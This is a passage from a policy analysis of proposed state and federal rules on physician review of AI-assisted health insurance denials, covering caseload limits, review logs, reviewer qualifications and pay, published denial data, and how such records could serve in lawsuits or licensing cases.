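A state could limit each reviewer to, say, 40 medical-necessity cases in an eight-hour day, an average of 12 minutes per case. A doctor working at Miller's pace would handle 120. The insurer would need three times as many doctors to decide the same number of requests, unless it let software approve more requests or stopped requiring prior authorization for some services.

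A daily limit on cases is more flexible than a minimum time per case because reviewers can spend less time on simple cases and more on hard ones. But the limit would have to count each patient separately, or an insurer could treat a batch of 50 claims as one case. It also wouldn't guarantee a good review, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had just as much time for each case.

Logs can show whether reviewers used the time they were given. The New York bill would require a reviewer to "open and document" the review of a patient's records before denying care, and insurers to report how long reviewers spent on each denial. The letter to the patient would also state the time spent and whether the reviewer read the actual records or "a prepared summary," so a reviewer who relied on a summary would have to lie to hide it.

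The penalties in the New York bill may be too small to change a large insurer's behavior. Fines would reach $10,000 for each willful violation but could not exceed $500,000 a year for an insurer. Spread over Cigna's 300,000 PxDx denials, that maximum would be less than $2 a claim, far below the roughly $135 Cigna expected to save on each denied nerve test. A reviewer would face up to $100,000 a year in fines, and regulators could also suspend an insurer's or reviewer's license.

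The Arkansas bill proposed stronger penalties for insurers. It would have let the state insurance commissioner fine an insurer $25,000 for each finding of noncompliance, plus up to $10,000 a week until the insurer fixed the problem, and suspend new enrollment. The commissioner could also have required the insurer to compensate patients harmed by a violation.

State rules on logs would generally not apply to self-insured plans. *Establishing a National Framework for AI-Influenced Health Insurance Coverage Decisions* (Patrick and Adamala, 2025) proposes that Congress amend ERISA to require "audit-ready logging" and give independent auditors access to insurers' materials. The proposal would also require plans to document which clinician was responsible for each denial.

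### Matching specialties and naming reviewers

The American Medical Association's *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act* (2014), a model bill for state legislatures last updated in 2025, has the most detailed rules about who may deny care. It would allow only a physician licensed in the patient's state to deny care as medically unnecessary. That physician would have to belong to the specialty that usually manages the condition or provides the service, and have experience treating patients with the condition.

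A same-specialty requirement would address one of the problems in Gillen Washington's case, because Iinuma had never treated his immune disorder. Miller also said she often reviewed requests from doctors outside her specialty. But Jon Erickson would probably have met the requirement when he recommended against Terrold Dance's shoulder surgery, even though he had agreed never to operate again. For a rare disease, an insurer might struggle to find a qualified reviewer before the deadline. It could interpret "same specialty" loosely or approve the request, and approval would at least spare the patient the wait.

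The model bill would also let the treating clinician discuss the case by phone before a denial. The call would have to be with the physician responsible for the decision, so an insurer could not assign the calls to a colleague with no power to change it. But an insurer could still offer the call at a time when the treating clinician is in surgery.

The bill requires the physician who hears an appeal to review all the pertinent medical records, but its section on first denials does not require this. A specialist could therefore meet that section's qualifications and still sign a first denial after reading only a summary. Legislators could fix this by extending the records requirement to first denials.

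Under the model bill, a denial letter would give the reasons, the criteria used, and the reviewer's credentials and national provider number, which anyone can look up. The New York bill would add the reviewer's full name and a signed statement that the reviewer has the right training and no conflict of interest. Naming reviewers lets a treating clinician check them, as Dance's surgeon did with Erickson. It also exposes reviewers to angry patients, a serious concern since a gunman killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive in December 2024. A state could limit that risk by letting only the treating clinician and regulators see the name, but that would make it harder for patients to file a complaint or sue.

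Written reasons are easier to check when they are specific. The New York bill would require the letter to quote the criterion the patient failed to meet and explain why. *AI-Generated Denials* also calls for more specific letters, mainly so that patients can appeal. Even if AI wrote the letter, a treating clinician could point out a specific error, such as a claim that the patient can climb stairs when the chart shows otherwise.

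### Pay and protection from retaliation

Reviewers have less reason to disagree with a denial if their employer profits from it. Under some of its contracts, EviCore takes responsibility for paying claims and keeps what it doesn't spend. In ProPublica's example, an insurer spends $10 million a year on MRI scans. If EviCore held the cost to $9 million, it would keep the other $1 million or share it with the insurer. Cigna said the teams that develop EviCore's algorithms and work on client contracts operate separately from its reviewers.

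An older Illinois bill, the *Managed Care Utilization Review Act*, would have banned paying review agents according to how much they reduced or denied payment. The AMA's model bill bars physicians who decide appeals from having a financial interest in the outcome. Arkansas's bill extended that rule to initial denials.

These rules may not stop an insurer from rewarding speed. A reviewer whose raises depend partly on volume, as Day's did at Cigna, can earn more by reading less of each file, even without a bonus for denials. A broader rule would forbid linking reviewers' pay to denials or to the number of cases completed. Insurers could still reward reviewers for catching planted mistakes.

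Reviewers also need protection if they disagree with the software or take longer to read a file. Employment laws that protect whistleblowers offer a model. A state could bar insurers from disciplining reviewers for how often they reject proposed denials, and let reviewers fired for that reason sue for lost pay. Neither the New York nor the Arkansas bill includes such protection. An insurer could evade such a law by citing another reason for the firing or by not renewing a contractor's agreement, so the law might require the insurer to prove its reason when the reviewer had a record of disagreeing.

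### Publishing denials and their outcomes

*AI-Generated Denials* argues that Medicare's reforms have focused too much on the procedures that come before a denial. It recommends that federal officials collect and publish more data about results and make appeals easier. One advantage of this approach is that a regulator can measure wrongful denials without having to determine whether a doctor considered each case.

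Michelle Mello told Stanford Health Policy that insurers complain about being vilified but haven't shared information that would support their claims about AI's benefits. The AMA's model bill would require insurers to publish approvals and denials by specialty, service and reason, along with the results of appeals. State officials would then recommend ending prior authorization for services that insurers approve more than 80% of the time. With fewer routine requests, reviewers would have more time for the rest.

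Maine's LD 955 would have required a Maine-licensed physician to consider whether care was necessary, the treating clinician's judgment and how a denial would affect the patient's health before an insurer denied care with the help of AI. Kirk King's reviewer might have noticed the risk of seizures if required to consider the effect on his health. Insurers would also have reported the results of the physicians' reviews every quarter, which could have revealed how often the physicians disagreed with the software, a figure that is rarely available.

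In *Testimony of the Maine Medical Association*, Sedlack (2025) told legislators that doctors' groups supported the bill. The insurers' group AHIP (2025) opposed it. Rawlings-Sekunda argued that existing rules already required qualified professionals to evaluate denials and that the state already collected the information. She said quarterly reports would take much more work without giving regulators substantially more information. However, if the existing data covered only denials and appeals, they would not show how often physicians overrode the software.

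FastDemocracy's page on *An Act To Ensure Human Oversight In Medical Insurance Payment Decisions* (2025) shows that the committee voted against the bill on May 8, 2025, and that it died on May 20. A related bill, LD 1301, lasted until the next session but also failed, according to the Maine Legislature.

Published rates can also mislead. Few patients appeal, and in a survey cited in the American Medical Association's *Model act on insurer's use of AI* (2025), only 20% of physicians said they always do. Internal emails from late 2022 and early 2023 show UnitedHealthcare staff discussing how machine learning could predict which cases would likely be appealed. Their stated aim was to make the correct decision earlier, but an insurer could use the same prediction to improve its published figures. Suppose it plans to deny 100 requests that it should approve, and 12 of those patients would appeal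 and win. If it approves those 12, it will have no successful appeals to report, and the other 88 will still go without coverage.

Denial rates also leave out requests that doctors stop making. In a little over a year, cardiology requests that EviCore reviewed for Vermont's Medicaid program fell by 38%. EviCore says doctors order fewer inappropriate services when they know someone will check, while doctors say the process discourages legitimate requests. Either way, the denial rate can fall while fewer patients get care. Regulators would also need to publish the number of requests and compare the results with those of a random second review.

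### Using the records in a lawsuit or board case

Some of these designs would give patients and licensing boards evidence that they now lack.

| Record | What it could help prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log of files opened and time spent | The reviewer did not examine the case | A reviewer can open a file without reading it |
| Decision saved before the software's answer appears | The reviewer first thought the care was necessary | The software may have supplied a good reason to change |
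| Planted-case scores | The reviewer often missed mistakes, and the insurer knew | They don't show what happened in this patient's case |
| Blind second review | A careful reviewer would have approved the care | Careful doctors can disagree |
| Signed statement in the denial letter | The reviewer was dishonest, if the log contradicts it | Someone else may have filled in the details |

A patient might lose coverage for her nursing-home stay, go home and fall. If the log shows that the reviewer signed the denial after 20 seconds without opening her file, she has strong evidence of breach, and under some proposals a court would presume it. She must also show that a proper review would have changed the result. If three independent doctors read the same file without knowing the decision and all approve the stay, she has good evidence that it would have. She would still have to establish that the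 reviewer owed her a duty, and ERISA could block the suit even if she proved all three.

Planted-case scores would be more useful to a licensing board than to a plaintiff suing the doctor, because courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove carelessness on one occasion by showing it on others. A board investigating repeated negligence looks for a pattern. If a doctor caught none of 20 planted mistakes in three tests in a row, the board could act without deciding whether any real patient needed the care. The same scores could help a patient show that the insurer knew about the problem and kept assigning cases to that doctor.

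Insurers worried about creating such evidence could make the tests easy or not test their reviewers at all. Many states keep hospitals' internal quality reviews out of malpractice suits for a similar reason, and insurers would probably ask for the same protection. A legislature could require the tests, publish each insurer's overall score and share individual reviewers' scores only with licensing boards. Patients should still be able to get the log for their own case, because it records how the reviewer handled their request.

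Several of these designs don't depend on new liability. An insurer could adopt approve-only software, planted cases, random second reviews or caseload limits on its own, and a state could require them of the insurers it regulates. Publishing the results would inform employers and regulators even if no patient sued. Signed statements and reviewers' names would achieve less if nobody could act on them, although a licensing board might already be able to punish a false statement. Protecting reviewers who disagree would probably require a new right for them to sue their employers.

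Regulators could also act on a failed test before anyone is hurt, which would help patients whose losses are too small for a malpractice suit.
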